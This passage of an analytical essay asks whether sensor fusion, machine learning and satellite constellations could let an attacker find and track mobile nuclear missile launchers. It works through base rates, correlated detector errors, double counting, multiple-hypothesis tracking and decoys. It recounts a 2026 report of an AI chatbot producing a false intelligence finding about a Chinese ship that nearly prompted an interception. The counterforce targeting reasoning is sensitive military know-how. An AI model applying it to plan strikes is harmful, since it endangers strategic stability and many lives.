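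Some of the low scores exaggerate the problem. A detector could lose marks for drawing a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to someone trying to find the tank. The researchers still conclude that a military detector needs training on military images.

### A search for missile sites

In an older experiment that comes closer to a real hunt, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched nearly 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites (*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*). They trained a neural network on fewer than 100 Chinese examples, and it averaged 98.2% accuracy in testing. It then processed 19.6 million image tiles and flagged about 9,300, fewer than one in 2,000. Grouping neighbouring tiles left about 2,100 candidate sites.

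In follow-up work at the same university, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) counted only 16 real sites in a search area of about the same size. If the two areas are the same, fewer than 1% of the candidates were real, which is close to the precision in the million-truck example.

Human reviewers made up for the network's low precision. Four people with no experience in image analysis each completed the search in about 42 minutes with the network's help, 81 times faster than searching the same area by eye and about as accurately. If they viewed every candidate, they spent little more than a second on each. At that pace, 20 analysts could review all 10,094 alarms in the million-truck example in about ten minutes.

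That would fit the time budget only if a glance is enough to recognise a launcher. An air-defence site is a fixed ring of launch pads up to about 250 metres across. Marcum and colleagues identified sites by their layout because the launchers were often away or under cover. Their method finds places where launchers might be, but an attacker still has to check whether one is there.

### Too few launchers to learn from

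In the best-known sceptical argument about recognition, Loss and Johnson (*Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, 2019) pointed out that pictures of commercial trucks are plentiful, while confirmed pictures of mobile missile launchers are scarce and may not include every model. A network trained on these pictures can improve its accuracy by rarely labelling anything a launcher, so it will miss real ones. Developers could add synthetic images, such as distorted copies of real launcher pictures, but Loss and Johnson expected this to cause more false alarms because some ordinary trucks would resemble the synthetic launchers.

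They added that a vehicle's shape does not always reveal its function, which matters for dual-use missiles such as the DF-26. Adversaries can also hide or alter their launchers, or corrupt the training data. And because a disarming strike happens only once, the attacker can't test its software in a real one beforehand.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) applied this to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's estimate that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of North Korea's roads. Loss objected that Lieber and Press assumed every launcher in view would also be recognised.

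Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons researcher, replied in the same magazine with *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019). He argued that spies, drones and satellites can collect the missing training images, and that outsiders can't judge how many a government has because the collections are secret. Analysts can check what the software finds and use their knowledge of an adversary's habits to narrow the search. He accepted that software may fail to recognise a launcher and that it probably won't threaten nuclear forces from day to day. But he argued that an attacker can wait, and needs only one brief period when it knows where all those forces are.

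Lopsided training data is a weaker objection to launcher detectors than it once was. Developers can make a missed launcher count for more during training or lower the detection threshold afterwards, though both increase false alarms. Marcum and colleagues built a useful search tool for air-defence sites with fewer than 100 examples. Those sites are easier to recognise than trucks, but the experiment shows that a small collection doesn't rule out a working detector.

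Few-shot learning, in which a program learns a new category from a handful of labelled examples, also weakens the argument. Liu and colleagues first trained networks on their 40 civilian vehicles, then gave them five examples of each new type from other radar collections. The earlier training helped a lot with vehicles and aircraft, but not much with ships. A government could therefore do much of the training on ordinary trucks before using its few pictures of launchers.

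Liezenga and colleagues cite successful earlier work with synthetic images and recommend more, but Liu and colleagues warn that simulated radar images differ from real ones in background, graininess and how the target reflects. Whether synthetic images of launchers would cause the false alarms that Loss and Johnson predicted depends on how realistic the images are, and neither group tested that on launchers.

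Large pretrained models have not solved the problem of unfamiliar terrain. In Shaya's tests on new scenes, SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 16.8%, while a network pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 22.8%. SARATR-X also relied more on the background, correctly identifying 79% of the MSTAR vehicles even when they were blacked out. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on new scenes, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and the other network at 16.5%, but both scores are poor.

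All these models are small and public. The tests did not include the strongest general-purpose models of 2026 or a classified system trained on a government's own archive, and either might do much better. Pimpale expects AI companies to commission new data for the physical tasks that models still do badly, once those skills become valuable enough. New data on launchers would be harder to get, because the adversary owns them and decides when to show them.

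Loss and Johnson's warning about unfamiliar conditions has held up better than their warning about scarcity. An attacker could photograph launchers on exercises and parades for years and still know little about how they look under netting in a forest in wartime. It could test its software during exercises, but only on launchers it had already found some other way, so the results would not include the ones it missed.

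In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green thought machine learning could in principle help locate launchers by sifting large amounts of data, but that the need to do it in real time would limit its value. They also noted that an adversary can design inputs that make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Narrowing the search

The essay *ai and isr* describes the hunt for launchers as a signal-and-noise problem, a kind that machine learning is unusually good at solving. An attacker can also remove much of the noise before running the detector by examining fewer trucks.

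A heavy launcher needs a strong road, starts from a known garrison and usually travels with other vehicles. Suppose the attacker can use these facts to ignore all but 10,000 of the million objects, and that 80 of the 100 launchers remain. The base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.8%. The original detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, now flags 76 launchers and 99 other objects, so 43% of its alarms are real. Narrowing the search raises precision almost as much as adding a second independent detector.

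The United States prepared in this way for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Loss describes how fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands jointly mapped likely launch areas for Iraq's Scud missiles, the roads the launchers might use and where they could hide. No Scuds appeared during the campaign, so the maps were never tested.

Narrowing the search misses the 20 launchers outside the search area, however good the detector is. If the attacker adds a second independent detector inside the area, almost 99% of alarms are real, but the two detectors together find only 72 of the original 100 launchers. A defender that guesses which places the attacker is ignoring can send more launchers there.

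The attacker may also count the same clue twice. A network trained on pictures of launchers on concrete pads may have learned to recognise the pads, just as Shaya's networks learned the ground around the vehicles. If the attacker then searches only near pads, the network's false-positive rate will be higher there than it was across the whole country. If the rate in the smaller area were 5%, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 43% to 13%.

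## When several sensors make the same mistake

In the search for 100 launchers among a million truck-sized objects, only 0.94% of a single detector's alarms were real. Adding a second detector raised the share to 47%, but the example assumed that the two detectors' errors were unrelated. Most of the benefit of sensor fusion depends on that assumption, which is often false for real sensors.

### How evidence multiplies

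The first alarm multiplies the odds that an object is a launcher by 95, raising them to about 1:105. A second alarm multiplies them by 95 again, to roughly 0.9:1, a probability of 47%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent given the truth, a condition called conditional independence. Two good detectors will often agree simply because both respond to launchers, and that agreement does no harm. The condition applies to launchers and ordinary trucks separately. For ordinary trucks, with A₁ and A₂ for the two alarms, it is

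P(A₁ and A₂ | not L) = P(A₁ | not L) × P(A₂ | not L),

and the same must hold for launchers, with L in place of "not L".

Assuming that sensors err independently greatly reduces the number of measurements an attacker needs. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017) uses this assumption to write the probability of any pattern of alarms as a product of the individual sensors' rates. Five sensors can produce 32 patterns of alarm and silence. If their errors are independent, an attacker can calculate how often ordinary trucks produce each pattern from five false-positive rates. Otherwise the attacker may have to measure 31 separate frequencies, some of them for very rare patterns.

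### What a small correlation does

Correlated errors are mistakes that several sensors or models tend to make on the same cases. The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the detectors always make the same ones. If each detector has a false-positive rate p, the share of ordinary trucks that both flag is

joint rate = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are uncorrelated, both flag 0.01% of ordinary trucks. With a correlation of 0.2, both flag 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.21%. The first term is the rate expected from coincidence, and the second is the excess from shared mistakes.

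| Correlation | Ordinary trucks that both flag | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 595 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 2,080 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

The table applies the same correlation to launchers, which makes little difference because both detectors catch between 90 and 95 of them in every row.

A correlation of 0.2 makes the second detector much less useful because detectors with independent errors would very rarely flag the same truck by mistake. Once the first detector has wrongly flagged a truck, the second has a 21% chance of flagging it too, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second alarm therefore multiplies the odds by less than five, instead of by 95.

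It also takes very few lookalike trucks to produce such a correlation. Suppose 2,000 of the million objects, one in 500, are crane lorries or heavy transporters that both detectors always misclassify as launchers. Suppose also that each detector flags the remaining trucks independently, at a rate that keeps its overall false-positive rate at 1%. The correlation is then very close to 0.2. A third detector with the same weakness would also flag all 2,000 lookalikes, so precision would stay at about 4%.

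A correlation of 0.2 raises the number of joint alarms from 190 to 2,171. Striking them all at seven warheads each would take about 15,000 warheads instead of 1,330.

Physicists have the same problem when they compare two detectors to look for gravitational waves. When the detectors share noise, *Detecting gravitational waves from inspiraling binaries with a network of detectors* replaces the simple product of false-alarm probabilities with a conditional probability, the chance of a false alarm in one detector given a false alarm in the other. Physicists can estimate that probability by recording noise for months, but an attacker has to estimate it while the target country is trying to mislead the attacker's sensors.

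### Where shared mistakes come from

A defender can cause shared errors deliberately by using decoys. A dummy launcher with the right outline can fool a camera, metal panels can give it the right radar echo, and a heater can imitate a warm engine. Suppose the defender puts out 100 decoys that set off both detectors as often as real launchers do, and the detectors are otherwise independent. Precision falls from 47% to 32%, yet the correlation across all million objects is only about 0.01. An attacker who had tested the detectors on civilian traffic and found almost no correlation would have learned nothing about the decoys.

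Weather and terrain mostly cause sensors to miss the same launchers. Cloud blocks both optical and thermal cameras, and a tunnel blocks everything overhead. An attacker worried about misses can count an object as a target if either of two detectors flags it, but this produces nearly twice as many false alarms as using one detector. If each detector misses 5% of launchers independently, 0.25% escape both, or about half a launcher out of Russia's 198. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, 1.2% escape both, or more than two launchers.

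Recognition programs can also learn to rely on the same misleading cues from the same training data. If a radar network and a camera network have both learned to rely on concrete pads, both may misidentify a crane lorry parked on one, even though the sensors work on different physical principles.

Several studies have measured shared errors in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

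Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, which suggests that buying from different suppliers might help. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models of the same family and unrelated ones. Some of the shared error may come from the questions themselves, just as any program may mistake certain trucks for launchers.

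None of these models was searching radar images, and two programs using different sensors should have less in common than two chatbots trained on much the same text. The human figures are still a useful guide to scale. In the launcher example, a correlation of 0.1 would give a precision of about 8%, and a correlation of 0.3 would give about 3%.

Cueing means using one sensor's alarm to decide where to point another. It is harmless unless the alarm also changes the standard for judging the second image. An analyst who knows that radar has already flagged a vehicle may accept a vaguer picture as confirmation. If this raises the second check's false-positive rate from 1% to 5% and its detection rate from 95% to 99%, about 94 launchers and 500 ordinary trucks would pass both checks, for a precision of 16%.

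### Counting the same report twice

A single report can also reach the attacker's commanders by several routes. Suppose a satellite image goes to an intelligence agency and a regional headquarters, and each writes its own assessment. A fusion centre that treats the two assessments as separate evidence will double count the image. It will multiply the odds by 95 twice and put the chance of a launcher at 47%, when the image supports only 0.94%.

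Double counting also makes positions look too precise. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two stations that repeatedly send each other their estimates and merge them with a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining such reports, as if each message contained new information. If both start with the same report of a launcher's position, with a typical error of 400 metres, the stated error falls to 283 metres after one exchange and 111 metres after five. The real error is still 400 metres because nobody has observed the launcher again.

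The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, stations send only what each new measurement adds instead of their full estimates. This is harder when agencies and allies share reports, because they may hide where a report came from to protect the source.

Covariance intersection is a way of merging estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. For two estimates of one quantity with error variances P₁ and P₂ (a variance is the square of the typical error), it computes

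1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that operators choose to make the result as precise as possible. The position is an average with matching weights. Ordinary fusion adds the two terms at full strength. Here the weights sum to one, so the same information never counts more than once.

Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives an example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a merged variance of 0.5, which is right if the errors are independent but too low if one estimate is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1 in either case. Engineers call an estimate consistent if its stated error is no smaller than its actual error. Covariance intersection keeps the merged estimate consistent whatever the correlation, provided both original estimates were consistent.

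Covariance intersection gives a less precise estimate. For two sensors with errors of 400 and 300 metres, ordinary fusion gave a combined error of 240 metres. Covariance intersection gives 300 metres, so the worse sensor adds nothing. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the real error under ordinary fusion is 292 metres, while the calculated error is still 240. If they are perfectly correlated, the real error is 336 metres, and the attacker would have done better to ignore the worse sensor.

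Covariance intersection does better when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one locates the truck to within 100 metres east to west and 400 metres north to south, and the other does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives 137 metres in both directions, against 97 metres if the errors are independent. The area of uncertainty is twice as large as under independence but less than half of what either sensor gives alone. Cros, Amblard and colleagues worked on a less conservative version that uses correlated parts of the errors in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (2024).

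The difference between 97 and 137 metres hardly matters for a nuclear warhead that disables any launcher within 3 km. It matters more for conventional weapons, or when the reports are predictions of where a truck has driven and the errors can be kilometres. Covariance intersection also can't help if both sensors have accurately located a decoy.

Yes-or-no alarms need a different correction. When sensors are independent, the best rule weights each alarm and adds up the results. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) shows that when sensors are correlated, the rule needs extra terms for alarms that occur together. To set those terms, the attacker has to know how often the sensors agree on launchers and on ordinary trucks.

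### Good detectors and a misleading picture

A detector is calibrated if, for example, a tenth of the objects to which it gives a 10% chance of being a launcher are launchers. Both detectors in the example can be calibrated, with each giving flagged objects a 0.94% chance and 0.94% of those objects being launchers. But a fusion program that multiplies their evidence as if it were independent will report a 47% chance for objects that both flag, when the true share at a correlation of 0.2 is 4%. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this error, so the attacker also has to calibrate the fused probabilities.

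*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends checking position estimates by comparing their actual errors with the stated ones. If the stated variance is right, the squared error divided by that variance should average one. In Graf's example, where ordinary fusion combines two copies of one estimate, this ratio would average two. The textbook treats a persistent mismatch as a sign that the designers have overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise.

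The test needs paired data, with both sensors observing the same objects at the same time, because studying each sensor separately can miss correlated errors. Graf gives an example in which one component of two sensors' errors has a correlation of 0.9, even though the sensors look complementary because their largest errors point in perpendicular directions.

An attacker can fairly easily collect paired data on ordinary trucks. If it ran both detectors over 10,000 vehicles that it knew were not launchers, it would expect about one joint false alarm if the detectors' errors were independent, and about 21 if the errors had a correlation of 0.2. It could run this test at home on vehicles like those it expects to find abroad, so this is one of the few parts of the problem that it can measure in peacetime. But the result would hold only for similar terrain and traffic, and it wouldn't cover decoys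 that the defender first uses in wartime.

### The Chinese ship

A false report in 2026 showed how a fused judgement can spread through a military organisation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot combined open-source intelligence with secret government signals intelligence. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

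The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The military planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

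Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the interception. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon gave no comment, so the public account rests on anonymous sources.

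Some of them told CNN that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They also said that the services had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees military AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

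The error arose when the chatbot combined the open sources with the intercepts. CNN's account doesn't show that both were wrong, or that either mentioned nuclear components, so the case is not a clean example of two sensors making the same mistake. But because the chatbot's report drew on two kinds of intelligence, an officer could reasonably take it for better evidence than either kind alone, although it contained only one judgement, by one program. The mistake happened under direct human supervision, as Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, but a person who sees only the program's conclusion is a poor independent check on it.

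Commanders targeting launchers would also receive finished assessments that don't show how many separate observations lie behind them. But much else differs from the ship case. Engineers can test a launcher detector's scores on thousands of images, whereas the chatbot was answering a one-off question. A launcher driving in the open is visible from above, unlike cargo inside a ship. Sailors can also board a ship and inspect its cargo before anyone takes an irreversible step.

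The officials also had time to trace the report to its origin. In the worked time budget, staff have ten minutes to identify one truck, and a search with correlated detectors would produce more than 2,000 candidates at once. Staff could not trace each one by hand in that time. Software could do it quickly if every report included a record of the observations behind it, and those records would also prevent much of the double counting.

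### What different sensors can still do

Combining detectors helps even when they make many of the same mistakes. At an error correlation of 0.2, the second detector removes nearly 80% of the false alarms and loses about four launchers. If the attacker then adds a third detector with errors unrelated to those of the first two, precision rises from 4% to 81%, with about 87 launchers still on the list. The attacker therefore gains far more from one new kind of evidence than from several more programs that analyse the same kind of image.

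Signals intelligence could help catch mistakes that cameras and radars share. A crane lorry can look like a launcher to both, but it doesn't exchange messages with a missile brigade. A decoy that had to fool all three would need the right shape, radar echo, heat and transmissions. If the attacker also watched for movement, the decoy would need an engine, a driver and probably an escort. It would then cost much more than a plywood or inflatable dummy, and the defender could afford fewer of them. Simple decoys can still be worth building, because they only have to fool the sensors overhead at the time, and they also make it harder to count what a strike has destroyed.

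The defender can counter signals intelligence more cheaply by keeping its real launchers off the radio. Suppose the attacker's signals sensor picks up only 40% of the launchers because the other crews stay silent or use buried cables, and its errors are otherwise unrelated to those of the first two detectors. Requiring all three detectors to agree leaves about 36 launchers and 21 ordinary trucks, a precision of 64%. The first two detectors also flagged another 55 launchers and about 2,060 ordinary trucks, which the attacker can't tell apart any better than before.

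## Keeping track of a launcher across gaps

Even an error-free detector would give an attacker a launcher's position only at the moment the image was taken. Detecting a launcher means establishing that one is in view, and locating it means working out its coordinates at that time. Track custody is continuous knowledge of where a particular launcher is, which the attacker has to maintain across every revisit gap, the time between two successive looks at the same place.

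Custody is valuable because it preserves an identification. A camera at a garrison gate may show beyond doubt that a truck is a launcher. The attacker can then follow the truck for days as an anonymous radar dot, without having to pick it out from a million others again. If custody breaks, the attacker has to start searching again.

### Which truck is it?

Suppose a satellite observes a launcher on a road, and the next observation comes ten minutes later. At 40 km/h, the truck can be anywhere within 6.7 km of where it was seen, an area of about 140 square kilometres. If there is one similar truck for every ten square kilometres (an invented density), the attacker has 15 candidates, the launcher and 14 others. Without other information, a guess would be right one time in 15. Picking out the launcher is the association step of sensor fusion applied across a gap in time, which engineers call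 data association.

A launcher's last known speed and direction narrow down which vehicle it could be. A launcher that was driving steadily north is probably about 7 km further north, and there may be only one other truck near that spot. But drivers stop and turn, and a crew that suspects surveillance can do so on purpose.

Some association errors matter more than others. If the attacker confuses two real launchers with each other, it still knows where both are, but if it confuses a launcher with a timber lorry, it follows the lorry without knowing it has lost the launcher.

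### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

A simple tracking program picks the best match at each look and discards the alternatives. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several explanations open until later evidence separates them. For a launcher last seen approaching a road junction, it works like this:

1. The program predicts where the launcher could be at the next look, with an uncertainty that grows with the gap.
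2. It ignores any vehicle that the launcher could not have reached. Say two remain: truck X on the north road and truck Y on the east road.
3. It lists the possible explanations. The launcher is X, or it is Y, or it has gone under cover and both trucks are ordinary traffic.
4. It scores each explanation by how well it fits the predicted position and speed, and by how often the sensor misses vehicles. Suppose the scores come to 50% for X, 30% for Y and 20% for a hidden launcher.
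5. It drops explanations with very low scores, carries the others forward and repeats the process at the next look.

At that next look, Y has stopped in a clearing beside three other vehicles. Suppose a launcher would do this 60% of the time and an ordinary truck 10% of the time. Multiplying each score by the matching figure gives 0.05 for X, 0.18 for Y and 0.02 for a hidden launcher. Dividing by their total, 0.25, gives probabilities of 20%, 72% and 8%. A program that had kept only X after the first look would now be following a vehicle with a 20% chance of being the launcher.

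The drawback is that the number of explanations grows quickly. If it triples with every look, there are 59,049 after ten looks, so the program has to discard most of them and may discard the true one. Following many vehicles together helps a little, because two tracks can't both belong to the same truck. Identifying the truck on one track therefore rules it out for the other tracks.

Learned re-identification adds a comparison of appearance. Engineers train a neural network on pictures of the same vehicles taken at different times and from different angles. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for the same vehicle closer together and the lists for different vehicles further apart. The tracking program can then use the distance between two lists as part of its score.

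Suppose a good match between two pictures multiplies the odds that they show the same truck by 20. If 14 other trucks were equally likely before the match, the chance of being right rises from 7% to 59%. If there was only one other truck, it rises from 50% to 95%, and reaching 99.9% would take a match that multiplied the odds by 999.

Matches that strong are plausible for a drone close enough to record dents, stains and how a tarpaulin is tied. They are much less plausible for a satellite image in which the whole truck covers a few hundred pixels, especially if the two images are taken from different angles, which caused many errors in Shaya's and Liu's tests. A crew can also change the tarpaulin while the truck is in a tunnel.

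### A day with 144 gaps

With a look every ten minutes there are 144 gaps in a day. If the attacker carries a launcher's track correctly across 99.9% of gaps, and failures are independent, the chance of holding that launcher all day is

0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Of 100 launchers, the attacker would lose track of about 13 in a day. The chance of keeping track of all 100 is 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. Even for China's 28 DF-41 launchers, it is under 2%. To have a 90% chance of keeping track of all 100 launchers for a day, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about seven per million gaps.

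Looking more often creates more gaps but makes it easier to track the launcher across each one. If the attacker looks every minute instead of every ten, the area the truck could have reached between looks is a hundred times smaller, and in open country it would contain a hundredth as many rivals. If failures fell in proportion, the attacker would lose track of between one and two launchers a day instead of 13. On a single road, the number of rivals falls only tenfold, and the tenfold rise in the number of gaps cancels out that gain.

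### Finding lost launchers again

The calculation so far treats a lost launcher as lost for good, but an attacker would keep looking, and even a scan that finds nothing helps narrow the search. Suppose a lost launcher is equally likely to be on any of five roads, and a radar with a 90% chance of detecting it scans one of them and finds nothing. The probability for that road drops from 20% to about 2%, and for each of the others it rises to 24%. The attacker can then concentrate on the other four roads, and on the bridges and junctions the launcher would have to pass.

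Let f be the chance of losing a launcher at each look and r the chance of recovering a lost one. In the long run the attacker holds each launcher for a share r / (r + f) of the time. With f at 0.1% and a look every ten minutes, the results for 100 launchers are:

| Average time to recover a lost launcher | Launchers lost at a typical moment | Chance of holding all 100 at that moment |
|---|---|---|
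| 1 hour | 0.6 | 55% |
| 6 hours | 3.5 | 3% |
| 24 hours | 12.6 | About 1 in 700,000 |
| Never | 64 after a week, and rising | Effectively zero |

An attacker does much better if it can find launchers again after losing track of them. If finding each one takes six hours, the attacker would be tracking all 100 at once for about 42 minutes a day on average. If it can choose when to strike, as Kallenborn suggested, it could wait for one of those periods.

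It would also have to know that the moment had come. Suppose that in one gap out of 10,000 the program starts following an ordinary truck instead of the launcher, and that the mistake takes a day on average to discover. Then, on average, between one and two tracks are wrong at any time. When the display shows all 100 launchers, the chance that every track is right is 24%.

These figures also assume that losing track of one launcher doesn't make losing another more likely. But a storm could break dozens of tracks at once, and so could an order from the defender for every unit to move under cover on the same night. An attacker might therefore be able to track nearly every launcher in a quiet week but lose many of them at the start of a crisis.

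### What breaks custody

An attacker can keep custody of a launcher that enters a tunnel if it knows every exit and can watch them all. It loses custody if there is an exit it doesn't know about, if nobody is watching when the launcher leaves, or if several similar trucks come out together. CSIS analysts describe North Korean missile bases with underground shelters for the launchers, often in narrow dead-end valleys. The shelters hide the launchers, but a dead-end valley gives the attacker only one way out to watch.

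Trees hide vehicles from cameras and from the short-wavelength radars that produce the sharpest images. In cities, tall buildings block the view of the street, and there are many more lorries that could be mistaken for a launcher.

Satellite cameras can see the ground only about 30% of the time over land because of darkness and cloud, according to Fetter and Sankaran. They checked hourly weather for 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four had daylight and clear enough skies at the same time for only 64 of 8,760 hours. They concluded that even continuous camera coverage from orbit should not seriously threaten nuclear forces.

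Radar avoids those limits, but it views the ground at an angle, so hills cast shadows. For a satellite 30 degrees above the horizon, a 500-metre ridge hides about 900 metres of ground behind it. For a drone 300 km away, flying outside the border at an altitude of 18 km, the same ridge hides about 14 km.

A slow truck is also hard to distinguish from the ground. A satellite in low orbit moves at around 27,000 km/h, so a truck's 40 km/h changes the radar echo very little. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has detected cars moving at 8 km/h, according to Fetter and Sankaran. But a moving-target radar measures only the part of a vehicle's speed that is towards or away from it. If 8 km/h were the minimum it could detect, a truck driving at 40 km/h would escape detection on about one-eighth of possible headings, those almost directly across the radar's line of sight.

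When the truck stops, the attacker has to switch from moving-target radar to radar imaging. A radar can scan a wide area coarsely or a small area in detail. To find the parked truck, the attacker needs the detailed mode pointed at the right place before the truck leaves again. Every stop therefore adds another switch at which the attacker can lose track of the truck.

Even in a perfect image, a mobile launcher can be indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put an intercontinental missile and its launcher inside a vehicle that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same when loaded. There were hundreds of thousands of these ordinary lorries on Soviet roads. Almost the only way to follow such a launcher from above would be to track it from the factory or garrison gate onward, and a single mistaken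 match between sightings would lose it.

The defender can also interfere with the sensors. Jammers can drown out radar echoes over a launcher's route at critical moments. Attacks on satellites would do more lasting damage. According to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a single nuclear detonation in space could reach about 20% of the low-orbit band at once, and trapped electrons could damage satellites for months or years afterwards. Such a detonation would also hit the defender's own satellites and be an enormous escalation. Shooting down satellites one at a time is less effective against large constellations, because many satellites would remain and the owner could launch replacements.

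### The 24-minute estimate

Lieber and Press made the best-known argument that sensors are closing these gaps. In their 2017 analysis of North Korea, as Horowitz and colleagues describe it, radar satellites would pass about every 24 minutes, and drones and other sensors would add to the coverage. Horowitz and colleagues objected that in a disarming strike the attacker must track every launcher, which is much harder than tracking one.

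Lieber and Press still called finding mobile forces a major challenge in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their argument, but they said it had become much easier since the 1991 Gulf War. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, added that long-endurance drones outside an enemy's airspace can supply a stream of data instead of snapshots, and that AI is helping to pick moving targets out of the background.

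Critics focused on what a launcher crew could do in a 24-minute gap between satellites. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the crew can know when the next one is due. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argued that launchers could move only during the gaps and hide in between. The attacker would then become less certain of a launcher's location with every move, and the launcher would stay lost as long as it could keep hiding.

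A crew driving at 40 km/h can cover about 13 km in each 24-minute gap and still have four minutes to get under cover. After three moves, the launcher could be 40 km from its last known position, somewhere in an area of up to 5,000 square kilometres. Better recognition software would not have helped, because the launcher was never in a satellite's view during these moves.

This tactic requires suitable cover every 13 km or so and an accurate timetable for every sensor. The attacker could map the cover in advance and watch it with drones or ground sensors that have no fixed timetable. Lieber and Press made a similar point in a 2018 reply in the newsletter *Physics and Society* to letters from Alvin Saperstein and from Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald. Carr and MacDonald had complained that Lieber and Press listed improvements for the side that seeks but ignored those for the side that hides.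 Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but said that having to time moves around a growing number of radar satellites and also counter ground sensors makes a launcher crew's job much harder than it was a few decades ago. Rich countries would find this easier than poor ones.

In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites, the attacker's growing uncertainty about the launchers' locations between detections, and strikes on both a major nuclear power and a lesser one. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that other scholars underestimate the difficulty because they implicitly assume that crews operate their launchers badly.

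Some crews may well operate their launchers badly, particularly if they seldom practise spending long periods in the field. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that scholars have relied too much on models of sensor coverage and on the experience of 1991, and that China's mobile launchers are considerably more vulnerable than policymakers may think. MacDonald's results are strongest as evidence of what a well-trained force could achieve, and don't establish how a particular force would behave in a war.

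### Small satellites and machine learning

Fetter and Sankaran examined whether cheap satellites and machine learning could change the balance. They started from a 2007 Congressional Budget Office design for 21 large radar satellites, which would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The constellation could have imaged a given area at one-metre detail only 20–40% of the time, and followed fairly fast-moving vehicles 40–67% of the time at best. Raising imaging coverage to 75% would take 88 satellites, or 300 for ten-centimetre detail. At about $1 billion per extra satellite, either expansion was far too expensive.

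Radar satellites have since become much cheaper, but the saving per square kilometre surveyed is modest. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85 kg satellites that cost $5–10 million and can record detail down to 25 centimetres. Each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites could. On that measure, matching 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, which would cost $44–88 billion before launch, compared with $88 billion for the large ones.

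Thousands of the small satellites would pass over any one place far more often than 88 would. That would help an attacker that already knows roughly where a launcher is and needs frequent looks at a small area, but it would help less with the initial search of a whole country. Building thousands is now conceivable, since SpaceX had 7,852 Starlink communication satellites in steady operation in March 2026, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

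They are more doubtful about the software that would have to interpret the data. They estimate about 100 false targets for every true one at a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, so the base-rate problem could be even worse than in the million-truck example.

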